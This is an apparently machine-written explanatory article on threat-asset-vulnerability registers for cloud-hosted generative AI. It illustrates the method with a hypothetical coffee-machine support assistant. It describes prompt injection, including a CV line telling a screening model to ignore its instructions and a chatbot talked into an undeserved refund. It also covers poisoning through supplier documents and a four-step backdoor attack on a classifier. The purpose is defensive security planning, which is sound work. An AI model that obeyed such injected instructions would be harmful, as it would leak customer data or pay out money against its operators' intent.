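# Threat-asset-vulnerability registers for securing cloud-hosted generative AI systems

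## Assets, threats and vulnerabilities in a cloud-hosted generative AI system

A threat-asset-vulnerability register is a numbered record that links each threat to the asset it could harm and the weakness that would let it succeed. Security teams can build one for a cloud-hosted generative AI system, an application that runs on machines rented from a cloud provider and uses a model to produce text, code or images.

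Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders. The chatbot looks up orders through a database account that can read every customer's file. A stranger tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions and show someone else's orders, and it does. The customer files are the asset, and their disclosure through the stranger's message is the threat. The vulnerability is the database account, which can read far more than any one conversation needs.

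In most companies, different people know these facts. Whoever looks after customer data knows that the files are sensitive, a developer knows how much the account can read, and a security analyst knows how a stranger's message could exploit that access. Putting the facts in one row makes a fix easy to see. If the account can read only the files of the customer who has logged in, the stranger gets nothing by sending the message. A developer who wants to widen the account's access a year later can also see from the row why that would be risky.

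### The terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists nine definitions of *asset*. The most useful is anything that has value to a person or organisation. Several of the others include reputation alongside hardware and data. That is reasonable, but "reputation" could go in almost every row of a register, so including it doesn't help distinguish one row from another. It is more useful to name the thing whose loss would cause the damage, such as the customer files.

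NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1, 2012) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, whether or not anyone intends it. The guide distinguishes the threat from the threat source, which is whoever or whatever causes it. In NIST's example, the threat is a server going offline, and the source could be an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

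AI models do not quite fit NIST's types of threat source. A chatbot that misreads a request and deletes the wrong order is itself a threat source, even though no attacker is involved. NIST's types include failures of resources that the organisation controls, and disasters and failures beyond its control. A model hosted by another company belongs in the second group, alongside natural disasters, which is an odd classification for a component that the team chose and connected to its own database.

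A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system that a threat source could use. It is easy to confuse with a general type of weakness, which can occur in many systems. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists these types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, in which a developer writes a password directly into a program's code, where administrators cannot change it. When a developer makes that mistake in a specific product and the flaw becomes public, the flaw gets a different kind of identifier, a CVE, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. The shop's overpowered database account would get no CVE, because it exists only in one company's private set-up and not in a product that others use. Many of the vulnerabilities that matter most in a register are like this, so the team has to find and describe them itself.

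*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) follows the international standards ISO/IEC 27000 and 27005 in treating risk as the combined effect of a threat exploiting a vulnerability and harming an asset. The threat, vulnerability and asset are the three parts of a register's row. According to NIST, risk is typically a function of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

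A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a threat. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. The definitions of *residual risk* in NIST's glossary all refer to measures already carried out, so a control that is only planned does not reduce it. Even after the shop restricts its database account's permissions, the residual risk includes the possibility that a thief with a customer's stolen password will read that customer's orders.

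Each row in a register links one threat, one vulnerability and one asset, but a single event may involve several vulnerabilities and harm several assets. NIST warns that pairing threats and vulnerabilities one to one can cause problems even for a single system, partly because there are so many of both. Teams that keep a register accept that the same threat will appear in many rows.

### The path of a request

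Microsoft publishes a reference design for a company chatbot on its Azure cloud, the Baseline Microsoft Foundry chat reference architecture. Other designs differ in their details, but the stages in the table are common. The agent is the program that coordinates the documents, the tools and the model. The table lists the assets that a team would want to consider at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Assets at this stage |
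|---|---|---|
| User and gateway | The user's message passes through a firewall that filters out common web attacks. | The user's login and message; the certificates that encrypt the traffic |
| Application | The web application calls the agent and proves its identity with an account that the cloud platform manages. | Application code; the managed account and its access rights |
| Prompt assembly | The agent combines the user's message with the system prompt, which holds the developers' standing instructions. | The system prompt; the agent's settings |
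| Document retrieval | The agent searches a store of company documents for relevant passages. | The documents; the search index, which holds them in pieces |
| Tools | The agent calls other services. A second firewall lets traffic out only to approved addresses. | Credentials for each tool; the data and systems that the tool can change |
| Hosted model | The model reads the assembled text and produces an answer. | The text sent to the model; the model's weights, the numbers that training produced |
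| Logs and history | The agent saves the request, the answer and a list of the document stores it consulted, then replies. | Conversation history; files that users uploaded |

When listing assets in this design, it is easy to miss the copies of confidential text and the access rights of managed accounts. A confidential paragraph can exist at once in the original file, the search index, the text sent to the model and, if the answer quoted it, the saved history. A team that lists only the original file leaves the other copies unprotected. Microsoft's design needs no stored passwords or keys apart from the traffic certificates, which removes a common target for thieves. But an attacker who can steer the agent does not need to steal a password, because the agent already has access. The register should therefore include the rights attached to the agent's managed accounts, even when there is no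 secret to protect.

Most of the entries in the table are not specific to AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) treats the large language model (LLM) as one component among many and sorts the threats into conventional attacks on the platform, such as credential theft; attacks on the trained model itself; and conversational attacks, which use manipulated prompts or context. A register that covers only the last two categories leaves out conventional attacks on the platform.

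Whether a register should list model weights as an asset depends on how the company uses the model. A company that trains or adapts its own model has weights to protect, while one that only sends text to somebody else's model usually does not, though it still depends on that model's weights. NIST is writing security guidance, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, that treats training data, model weights and configuration settings as components to protect. (Under an executive order of September 2026, US agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence".)

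### Retrieved documents and prompt injection

The retrieval stage, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. For example, a shop's chatbot can use RAG to quote this week's returns policy without anyone retraining the model.

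RAG creates new risks because it makes documents part of the model's prompt. Nouyep and colleagues locate the danger at two trust boundaries, the points where material from a less trusted place enters a more trusted one. Outside documents, some of which an attacker may have written, cross the first when the system collects them, and they then stay in storage. Retrieved passages cross the second when the system puts them into the prompt, where they can influence the answer. Of the 38 attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued from the research literature, 12 enter with the documents. They also cite an experiment in which adding retrieval increased unsafe outputs in 8 of 11 models, even when the documents themselves were safe. A team that adds RAG to make answers more accurate should therefore expect new rows in its register, including some for risks that don't involve an attacker.

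Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The stranger in the shop example typed it straight into the chat. It is indirect when it arrives inside something the model reads. In an example from the news site The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may treat this line as a command, even though the recruiter sees an ordinary CV.

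SQL injection is a similar attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can largely prevent it by fixing the structure of the database command in advance, so that whatever the visitor types is treated only as data. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviews attempted remedies, including detecting injection attempts and training models to prioritise real instructions. The NCSC writes that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real powers that an outsider can talk into misusing them.

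The vulnerability column is for weaknesses specific to this system that the shop can change, such as a document store to which any supplier can upload files, or an agent that can issue refunds without a person's approval. "The model cannot distinguish instructions from data" is a general weakness of every chatbot, and nobody at the shop can fix it.

It is less clear how much attention prompt injection deserves compared with other risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranked it first in its list of risks to LLM applications published on 4 August 2026, as it had in both earlier versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) points out that recorded incidents are still relatively few. The list is a community ranking, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often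 the attacks succeed.

### Shared responsibility

Under shared responsibility, the cloud provider secures roughly what it runs, and the customer secures what it builds and configures on top. Responsibility for a single component can also be split. In Microsoft's design, the customer supplies the database that holds the conversation history and sets it up to survive an outage, while Microsoft's agent service manages the data inside. If the customer runs the agent software itself, it also becomes responsible for that layer's computing capacity, scaling and security.

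A cloud-hosted generative AI system may involve more than two parties. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a customer support chatbot that combines a company's own documents with Anthropic's Claude model, accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service. A weakness in the model, a fault in Bedrock or a carelessly set permission in the chatbot's code could each leak the same customer file, but the company can directly fix only the permission.

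### What sets the register apart

Companies keep other documents that overlap with the register. A general risk register covers anything that might go wrong for a project or business, from a late supplier to a lawsuit, usually with a probability, an impact and an owner for each risk. "Chatbot leaks customer data" would be a valid entry, even without the weakness that would allow the leak.

A threat model, which analyses a system's design, comes closer to a register. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* builds one around four questions from the security expert Adam Shostack: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. The resulting model contains data-flow diagrams, a list of threats and the measures against them. AWS writes each threat as a sentence with fixed slots for the source,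 prerequisites, action, impact and assets. In one example, somebody with access to a public chatbot injects prompts and gets back other patients' health data. The sentence has no slot for the vulnerability, so a reader can't tell from it why the database would return those records. A register has a column for the vulnerability. The other differences are small, because AWS numbers each measure and wants the team to revisit the model whenever the system changes significantly.

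A vulnerability scanner is a program that checks systems for known flaws and misconfigurations. Scans are fast and easy to repeat, and their findings can go straight into the vulnerability column. But NIST stresses that vulnerabilities also exist outside information systems, such as in poorly defined processes or dependence on outside suppliers. If nobody at the shop checks which documents go into the chatbot's store, that is a vulnerability a scanner can't find, because it isn't in a file or network port.

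### Where to begin

NIST describes three ways to start a register. In a threat-oriented analysis, the team starts with threat sources and events, develops them into scenarios, and looks for vulnerabilities relevant to those scenarios. For the shop, the team would ask what a fraudster with a web browser might try. In an asset/impact-oriented analysis, the team starts with critical assets and feared consequences, such as a leak of the customer files, and works back to the events that could cause them. In a vulnerability-oriented analysis, the team might start with the database account's excessive privileges, then ask what could exploit them and what would follow.

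All three use the same factors and involve the same activities in a different order, so in principle they should produce the same register. However, NIST warns that the starting point can bias the results, so that the team fails to identify some risks, and suggests that a second pass from another direction can improve the analysis. It gives no figures for how much a team misses by making only one pass.

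The fourth edition of ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO, 2022), the international standard that gives guidance on managing information security risks, describes two approaches to identifying them. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by PECB, a body that trains risk managers, explains both. In the event-based approach, the team considers at a high level where risks come from and how they affect the parties involved, and sketches strategic scenarios. In the asset-based approach, the team examines assets, threats and vulnerabilities in detail and builds operational scenarios, which help it estimate likelihood and choose treatments.

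A register with a threat, a vulnerability and an asset in every row looks like a product of ISO's asset-based approach, whichever of the three a team wrote down first. ISO does not treat starting from vulnerabilities as a separate approach. The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition of the standard, puts examples of vulnerabilities and methods for assessing them under the asset-based heading, next to the examples of threats. In practice, therefore, people who follow NIST use "asset-based" to describe what an assessment looks at first, while people who follow ISO mostly use it to describe how much detail the assessment goes into.

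## How a register is built and numbered

Whichever starting point a team chooses, it needs to record how its threats, vulnerabilities and assets connect. The simplest option is a grid, such as the threat-vulnerability-asset (TVA) matrix that Michael Whitman and Herbert Mattord teach in their information security textbooks. The matrix lists assets along one side and threats along the other, with the most important of each first. In each cell, the team writes the vulnerabilities that would let that threat harm that asset.

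Each vulnerability in the grid has a compound identifier. T1V1A1 is vulnerability 1 between threat 1 and asset 1, and T1V2A1 is vulnerability 2 between the same pair. Suppose threat 1 is a stranger's message to the shop's chatbot and asset 1 is the customer files. T1V1A1 could be the database account that can read every file, and T1V2A1 could be the lack of any alert when a single conversation opens hundreds of files.

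In *Risk Management*, a set of lecture slides for Webster University, Granneman has students review every asset against each threat. This is slow, but it makes a team consider pairs it would otherwise overlook. Six threats and six assets make a grid of 36 cells, in which a blank cell is easy to spot.

### The Colorado field case

*Using Threat Vulnerability Asset (TVA) Methodology to Identify Cyber Threats*, by Mejias, Shepherd and colleagues, describes a matrix that undergraduates drew up for a real software engineering firm in the US Southwest. Mejias teaches at Colorado State University-Pueblo, and a faculty security expert led the student team.

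The students began with the firm's assets. Managers chose four criteria and gave each a weight: 40% for importance to market share, and 20% each for effect on revenue, cost of replacement and effect on clients' trust. They then gave each of nine assets a score of up to 1.0 on every criterion. For the firm's patented software operations process, the weighted value came to:

0.7 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.9 × 20% + 1.0 × 20% = 76%

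The table lists the six assets with the highest values. The last column is recalculated from the same scores, with all four criteria weighted equally.

| Asset | Market share | Revenue | Replacement cost | Client trust | Weighted value | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software program patents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 92% | 92.5% |
| Engineering intellectual property | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
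| Operations and database servers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 78% | 75% |
| Patented software operations process | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 76% | 77.5% |
| Skilled labour force | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 74% | 75% |
| Supply chain management system | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 72% | 72.5% |

With equal weights, the servers fall from third place to joint fourth and the patented process moves up to third. Both orders are valid, because the weights are a judgement about what the business needs. If a team calls the servers "asset 3" because they came third, it will have to renumber them whenever the managers choose new weights that change their rank.

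The students also ranked 12 threats by a formula combining impact and probability. They kept only the top six threats and the top six assets for the grid, and told the managers that protecting everything would be unaffordable. The company website was one of the three assets they dropped, although a website outage stayed on the list of threats.

Their grid has threats down the side and assets across the top, but its cells contain codes for safeguards (controls, in the terms used here) where the textbook has vulnerabilities. S1 stands for firewalls, S5 for encryption, and S6 for staff training and security policies. All three appear in the cell where theft of intellectual property meets the software patents. An X marks a cell where the firm has no safeguard. The students used the Xs to identify vulnerabilities, which they found wherever an important asset faced a likely threat with no safeguard.

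Five of the six assets had no safeguards against social engineering, in which an attacker tricks employees. The firm's servers also had none against sabotage or the loss of a supply-chain vendor. The supply chain system, the lowest-ranked asset in the grid, had more safeguards than the patents. The students proposed non-disclosure agreements, a backup database and decoy systems to lure attackers, and they added ransomware to the list of threats.

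That is a useful result from a simple exercise for a team with little professional training, and managers can take in a grid of Xs at a glance. Mejias and colleagues caution that nobody can generalise from a single firm. The method is also limited because an X marks a missing safeguard without showing what is wrong. A full cell can be just as uninformative. The shop could have a firewall, encryption and well-trained staff, and its chatbot's database account could still read every customer's file.

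The students compiled a separate worksheet of vulnerabilities, but most of its entries are threats under the definitions used here, such as SQL injection, power failure and a labour strike. The worksheet has one likelihood figure for each asset. The students multiplied this figure by the asset's weighted value to rank the assets from V-1, the most vulnerable, to V-6. V-1 therefore refers to an asset, the software patents, whereas V1 in the textbook notation refers to a particular weakness. An engineer could learn from the worksheet that the patents needed attention, but not which weakness to fix.

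### Listing the vulnerabilities in each cell

Whitman and Mattord's notation avoids this problem because the team has to describe each weakness before numbering it. If the shop restricts its database account, it can close T1V1A1 and keep T1V2A1 open for the missing alert. In a grid of safeguards, the same repair would only add another code to the cell.

Compound identifiers become awkward when one weakness belongs in several cells. The overpowered account also lets the chatbot expose a customer's file by mistake, with no stranger involved. This is a different threat, so the account also appears in another cell, where it might be T2V1A1. The shop now has two identifiers for one weakness, and whoever fixes it has to find and close both entries.

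The textbook method also loses information in its final worksheet. *Risk Management*, another set of lecture slides, from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, lists columns for the asset, its impact, the vulnerability, its likelihood and a rating, but none for the threat. The worksheet covers only uncontrolled vulnerabilities, and Granneman likewise tells students that they can set aside a vulnerability once a control fully manages it.

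That keeps the list short, which suits a one-off assessment. It is a poor rule for a register that a team will use for years, because it removes the explanation for every control that works. The register should keep the row and mark it as controlled.

### From one table to linked lists

An alternative to a grid is a table with one row for each combination of threat, vulnerability and asset. *Information Security Risks Assessment* (Ayo, Ngala and colleagues, 2018) contains a 45-row example for a model organisation, a tax-collection agency in sub-Saharan Africa. Each row has an identifier, an asset and its owner, a threat, a vulnerability, and scores. The rows are sorted by risk but keep their identifiers, so the table begins with rows 16, 18 and 17. Because the identifiers are fixed, a reference to row 16 in an email still leads to the same entry after the scores change.

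Retyping the same facts in many rows has made the table harder to search and update. The asset "Reputation" has nine rows, and three of them misspell it as "Ruputation". A search for the correct spelling would miss those three, which include fraud by disgruntled employees, one of the higher-scoring risks. "Bad coding designs" in one row and "bad coding habits" in another are probably the same weakness, but a computer would treat them as different. If the agency appointed a new owner for its electronic data, somebody would have to edit nine rows.

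The layout may also have influenced the findings. Each of the five assets has exactly three threats, and each threat has exactly three vulnerabilities. Real weaknesses are unlikely to come in threes, so some rows may have been added just to complete the layout. Possible examples are two of the nine rows on staff, "general carelessness and forgetfulness" and "weak immune systems due to genetic variations".

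The team keeps separate lists of assets, threats, vulnerabilities and controls so that it only has to write down each item once. A further table, which database designers call a link table, records which items belong together, using only their identifiers. A single list would have to repeat entries because the relations are many-to-many. One threat can exploit several vulnerabilities, several threats can exploit the same vulnerability, and either can affect several assets.

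Facts about a single item go in that item's list, while facts about a combination of items go in the row that combines them. In the tax agency's table, for example, "disgruntled employees" has a likelihood score of 8 where the threat is fraud and 6 where it is data theft. Both scores could be right, since a disgruntled employee might find one crime easier than the other. With linked lists, the agency would describe disgruntled employees once and keep a separate score in each row.

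Controls need a link table too, because a row can have several controls and a control can appear in many rows. A small team can keep all of this in a spreadsheet, with one sheet for each list and drop-down menus that accept only existing identifiers. If one person maintains a register of only a dozen rows, a single flat table may be enough, because that person can check every row by eye.

### What each list contains

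The table sets out a workable minimum.

| List | Fields |
|---|---|
| Assets | Identifier; name; owner; classification, such as public or confidential; security requirements; every place that stores, moves or processes the asset; status |
| Threats | Identifier; description; threat source; matching entries in attack catalogues; status |
| Vulnerabilities | Identifier; description; the component with the weakness; how and when the team found it; CVE or CWE, if there is one; status |
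| Controls | Identifier; description; whether it prevents, detects or limits harm; owner; whether it is planned, working or withdrawn; date of the last test |
| Rows | Row identifier; one threat, one vulnerability and one asset, by identifier; owner; likelihood and impact; status |
| Links between rows and controls | Row identifier; control identifier |

The location field needs the most care in a generative AI system because the system makes so many copies of confidential text. *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) describes a risk assessment method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Teams using the method first profile each critical information asset, recording its boundaries, its security requirements and all the locations where it is stored, transported or processed. They then look for threats at those locations.

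Some fields in older guidance suit the cloud less well. Granneman suggests recording a machine's network address, serial number and physical location. A company that rents its machines may never learn the serial number or location, and the address can change whenever the provider replaces a machine. The name of the service and the account it runs under change less often. For people, the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga slides recommend recording positions instead of names. This also suits the owner fields, since positions usually outlast the people who hold them.

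A row should state which controls already exist, as well as which ones the team wants. In the Georgia Technology Authority's *Sample Risk Assessment Report Outline*, a US state government template, assessors number each observation, discuss a threat source and vulnerability as a pair, and identify existing controls before they judge the likelihood.

The field for a control's type lets the team check for gaps. AWS recommends at least one preventive and one detective control for every threat. The team can use the field to list threats that have no detective control and so could succeed without anybody noticing.

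### Rules for identifiers

Every identifier must be unique, and the team must never reuse one, even after deleting or retiring the entry, because old numbers will remain in tickets, test reports and emails for years. In the Colorado case, number 7 in the ranking of threats was a software design error. The students left that threat out of their grid and reused its number when they later added ransomware. This was unlikely to confuse anyone in a student project, but in a company, an old report about "threat 7" would now seem to be about ransomware.

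Changing what an identifier refers to has the same effect as reusing it. S6 first referred to the firm's existing staff training and policies, then to an enhanced version in the students' proposal. A reader who sees S6 in a cell can't tell whether the firm has that protection or only plans to have it without knowing which grid the cell is from. A separate number for the enhanced version would have prevented this ambiguity.

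An identifier should also leave out anything that can change, such as an entry's rank, owner, supplier or location. The Colorado weights show that ranks change, and an asset called AZURE-DB-01 becomes misleading when the company moves its database to another provider. A letter for the type of entry is safe, because a threat never turns into an asset. If the team files a weakness under threats by mistake, it retires that entry and creates a new one in the right list.

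Rows are also better identified by plain numbers than by their contents. If the threats, vulnerabilities and assets are numbered, a team could give each row a unique name such as T1V1A1, but that name would have to change if the team later decided that the row was about a different asset. A plain row number would stay the same. The software can still prevent duplicates by rejecting a second row with the same threat, vulnerability and asset.

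External identifiers should have their own fields. A CVE number helps match a vulnerability with a supplier's announcement, but it cannot be the main identifier because most weaknesses in a register don't have one. Publishers also revise their attack catalogues, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. In OWASP's list of risks to LLM applications, LLM02 was insecure output handling in the 2023 edition and is sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. The field should therefore include the edition as well as the number.

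The identifiers in AWS's guide to threat modelling follow most of these rules. The guide numbers every mitigation to make it easier to look up and reuse, and gives seven examples. M-001 fixes the structure of database queries in advance. M-002 filters input, M-003 checks prompts against a template, and M-004 checks that the output is relevant to the user. M-005 limits how much text the model can take in at once. M-006 checks permissions again before the model does anything risky, and M-007 applies least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs. The numbers don't encode importance or location, so they will not go out of date.

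M-007 applies least privilege to every component of the application, which is too broad for one control in a register. If a team restricted the chatbot's access to orders but forgot to restrict its access to saved conversations, M-007 would be only partly in place, and the register could not correctly list it as either present or absent. AWS expects least privilege to appear against almost every threat and sees that as a reason to give it priority. That makes sense for deciding where to spend money, but someone who wants to know what would happen if one permission changed needs a separate control for each permission.

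### A small register

In this hypothetical case, a company sells coffee machines online and has a support assistant that runs on a model hosted by a cloud provider. The assistant looks up orders, answers questions from a store of help documents, and pays refunds through a tool. Suppliers add the machines' manuals to the document store.

| Identifier | Entry |
|---|---|
| A-01 | Customers' order records |
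| A-02 | The money that the refund tool can pay out |
| A-03 | The help documents |
| A-04 | Saved conversations |
| T-01 | A customer types instructions that the assistant follows in place of the developers' |
| T-02 | Someone adds a document with hidden instructions to the store |
| T-03 | The assistant misreads an order number |
| V-01 | The assistant's account can read every customer's orders and conversations |
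| V-02 | The refund tool does not check whether the company owes a refund |
| V-03 | Suppliers can add documents without review |
| V-04 | The refund tool does not check whose order it is refunding |
| C-01 | The database returns only the logged-in customer's records (preventive, planned) |
| C-02 | A member of staff approves each refund before payment (preventive, working) |
| C-03 | Staff review each new document before it enters the store (preventive, planned) |
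| C-04 | A daily report lists refunds with no matching return (detective, working) |

Three threats, four vulnerabilities and four assets could make 48 combinations. Most are meaningless. For example, a misread order number would not harm the help documents through a lack of document review. The team's first version has six rows. The last column gathers the linked controls for convenience.

| Row | Threat | Vulnerability | Asset | What could happen | Controls |
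|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-001 | T-01 | V-01 | A-01 | A customer gets the assistant to show someone else's order | C-01 |
| R-002 | T-01 | V-01 | A-04 | A customer gets the assistant to show someone else's conversation | C-01 |
| R-003 | T-03 | V-01 | A-01 | The assistant shows a customer the wrong person's order | C-01 |
| R-004 | T-01 | V-02 | A-02 | A customer talks the assistant into an undeserved refund | C-02, C-04 |
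| R-005 | T-02 | V-03 | A-03 | A file with hidden instructions joins the help documents | C-03 |
| R-006 | T-03 | V-04 | A-02 | The assistant refunds the wrong order | C-02, C-04 |

R-003 involves no attacker. A customer asks about order 5172, and the assistant mistakenly looks up 5127. The assistant's account can read every customer's orders, so the database returns the record, and the customer sees a stranger's name and address. C-01 would prevent this by making the database return only the customer's own orders. But C-01 is only planned, so for now nothing reduces the risk. Once it is working, the team can mark V-01 as fixed and close R-001, R-002 and R-003 together. The team keeps all three rows in the register so that anyone who later considers removing C-01 can see what it prevents.

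In R-004, a customer writes that a manager has already agreed to a £200 refund as a gesture of goodwill. The assistant accepts this and sends a request to the refund tool, which pays any request in the right format. Two controls are working. An employee has to approve the refund before it is paid, and a paid refund appears in the next day's report as having no matching return. The residual risk is that a busy employee approves a plausible story and the mistake appears in the report only after the company has paid.

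Each row has to link a threat, a vulnerability and an asset. Suppose the team had instead recorded pairs, with one table matching threats to vulnerabilities and another matching vulnerabilities to assets. R-003 would supply the pair T-03 and V-01, and R-002 would supply V-01 and A-04. Joining the two tables would then wrongly link T-03 to A-04, implying that a misread order number could expose saved conversations. It could not in this system, because the company files conversations by customer login, not order number.

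A list of rows lacks the blank cells that prompt questions in Whitman and Mattord's grid. The team can restore them by having the software arrange the row numbers as a grid.

| | A-01 Order records | A-02 Refund money | A-03 Help documents | A-04 Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-01 Typed instructions | R-001 | R-004 | | R-002 |
| T-02 Hidden instructions | | | R-005 | |
| T-03 Misread order number | R-003 | R-006 | | |

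Some of the blanks are correct. A customer cannot damage the help documents by typing to the assistant, for example, because the assistant has no permission to change them. The blanks beside T-02 are more suspicious. When the assistant follows instructions hidden in a document, it has the same account and the same refund tool as when it follows instructions that a customer types. The team had thought about what a planted file would do to the document store and had stopped there. It adds three rows:

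- R-007 links T-02, V-01 and A-01, with controls C-01 and C-03.
- R-008 links T-02, V-01 and A-04, also with C-01 and C-03.
- R-009 links T-02, V-02 and A-02, with C-02, C-03 and C-04.

### Finding every row that depends on a control

Customers complain that refunds take too long, and a manager proposes to drop C-02, the approval by a member of staff. Before agreeing, the team can ask the register for every row that depends on it. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the request is short:

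```sql
SELECT r.row_id, r.threat_id, r.vulnerability_id, r.asset_id
FROM register_rows AS r
JOIN row_controls AS rc ON rc.row_id = r.row_id
WHERE rc.control_id = 'C-02'
ORDER BY r.row_id;
```

The query finds every link to control C-02 and returns the linked rows, R-004, R-006 and R-009. In a flat table where people had typed "staff approval" in some rows and "manual check of refunds" in others, the team would have to read every line to be sure of the same answer. The query can still miss rows if the register is incomplete. It would have missed R-009 before the team looked at the grid.

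The team can then check what else protects those three rows. C-04 applies to all of them, but it detects a bad refund only after the money has gone. R-009 also has C-03, but that control is only planned. Dropping the approval now would therefore leave all three rows without a working preventive control. If the company first reviews suppliers' documents and makes the refund tool check whose order it is, it will deal with R-006 and reduce the risk in R-009. R-004, the customer with a plausible story, will remain, so the manager will still need a faster way to check whether the company owes a refund.

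## Starting from assets

The main argument for listing assets first is that attacks change faster than the things they target. Researchers keep finding new ways to slip instructions into a chatbot's prompt, but the prompt still consists of the same few parts. A team that already knows who can add text to the prompt can assess a new attack of this kind without studying the whole system again.

The fullest statement of this argument is *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel. They contrast their method with frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the steps in attacks on AI. A defender using a catalogue takes one attack and looks for a weakness in the product that would permit each step, then searches the product again for the next attack. With the Intel method, the team analyses the product once and checks each new attack against the results.

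### Eight types of asset

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the AI parts of a system into eight types. The last column of the table shows how these types apply to the coffee-machine company, whose support assistant runs on a provider's model.

| Asset type | What it includes | At the coffee-machine company |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's message, earlier conversation, retrieved passages, tool descriptions and tool results | A customer's question, with passages from the manuals |
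| Outputs | Answers, error messages and requests to tools | A reply, or a request for a refund |
| Output details | Confidence scores, sources and explanations | The list of manuals behind an answer |
| Datasets | Data for training, validation or retrieval | The help documents |
| Model parameters | Weights, their updates, and the intermediate values that the model computes as it runs | Held by the provider |
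| Validation or monitoring criteria | The rules and thresholds for judging data or a model | The rule that puts a refund in the daily report |
| Validation or monitoring results | Error analyses, performance figures and alerts | The daily report |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, its training and data processing | The length of the passages into which the company splits its manuals |

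Validation results are assets to protect, because a report on where a model fails would help anyone who wants to make it fail. They are easy to leave out of the register because they look like paperwork.

This list omits two of the company's most important assets, the refund money and the order records. An order record appears only as a tool result, once the assistant has looked it up. The eight types are a checklist for the AI parts of the system, and a team adds them to its ordinary list of assets.

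### Nine attacker capabilities

Security teams usually describe harm to an asset as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each but do not divide availability.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Download every saved conversation |
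| Partially inspect | Read part of it | See one stranger's order |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from how the system behaves | Work out the system prompt from the assistant's answers |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Count calls to the refund tool |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter any part of it | Rewrite any help document |
| Make limited changes | Alter part of it, or alter it only within constraints | Edit a manual in ways that a reviewer would miss |
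| Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset | Word a message so that the assistant gives a particular answer |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read the rest | Supply a new manual |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | Delete the search index |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition for generative AI. A supplier who can add a manual but can't open any other document has little power by conventional standards, but if the system feeds documents to a model, adding that manual may be enough for prompt injection.

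Stronger capabilities usually include weaker ones, so the team records only the strongest one a vulnerability gives an attacker and assumes the rest. For example, it assumes that anyone who can rewrite an asset can also read it. This assumption is deliberately cautious, and the team can rule out a capability that does not apply. For each attack, the team records the weakest capability that would be enough to carry it out.

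### From a component to the whole

An attacker who controls one component of an asset typically gains a weaker capability over the whole asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of tool descriptions, which a model reads before it uses the tools. An attacker who can rewrite a description has full control of that text but can't see the user's question, and so can only contribute to the complete prompt.

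"Weaker" refers to how much control the attacker has, and the harm can still be severe. Once the malicious description is in the prompt, it can redirect the model as effectively as if the attacker had written the entire prompt.

Capabilities also pass from one asset to another. In a backdoor attack, somebody trains a hidden trigger into a model. The Intel example is an image classifier that screens advertisements:

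1. The attacker adds images with a faint pattern to the training data, labelled as harmless. This requires only the ability to contribute.
2. Training turns those images into influence over the model's weights. The model learns to treat the pattern as a sign that an image is harmless.
3. The attacker puts the same pattern on a prohibited advertisement and submits it, which requires limited changes to an input.
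4. The classifier passes the advertisement. The attacker has influenced the output, but only for images that carry the pattern.

The attack fails if either the first or the third step is impossible. For example, an attacker who has poisoned the training data gains nothing if they can't afford the advertising space.

A model partly memorises its training data, so someone who can only send it questions may be able to infer some of that data. A team that trains a model should therefore keep the dataset in its register after deployment, even if the live system holds no copy of it.

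The coffee-machine company does not train models, but its help documents have a similar path. A supplier can write anything in its own manual, which goes into the document store. The assistant puts passages from the store into its prompt, so the supplier can influence the assistant's outputs, including order look-ups and refund requests. Following this path would have led the team to R-007, R-008 and R-009, the three rows it missed at first.

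### Matching attacks to the system

The complete method has four steps. In register terms, the first describes threats, the second links vulnerabilities to assets, and the third connects the threats to those vulnerabilities and assets.

1. The team builds a knowledge base of attacks. It breaks each attack down into the assets that the attacker must affect and the minimum capability needed over each. The backdoor attack's entry, for example, requires the ability to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to inputs.
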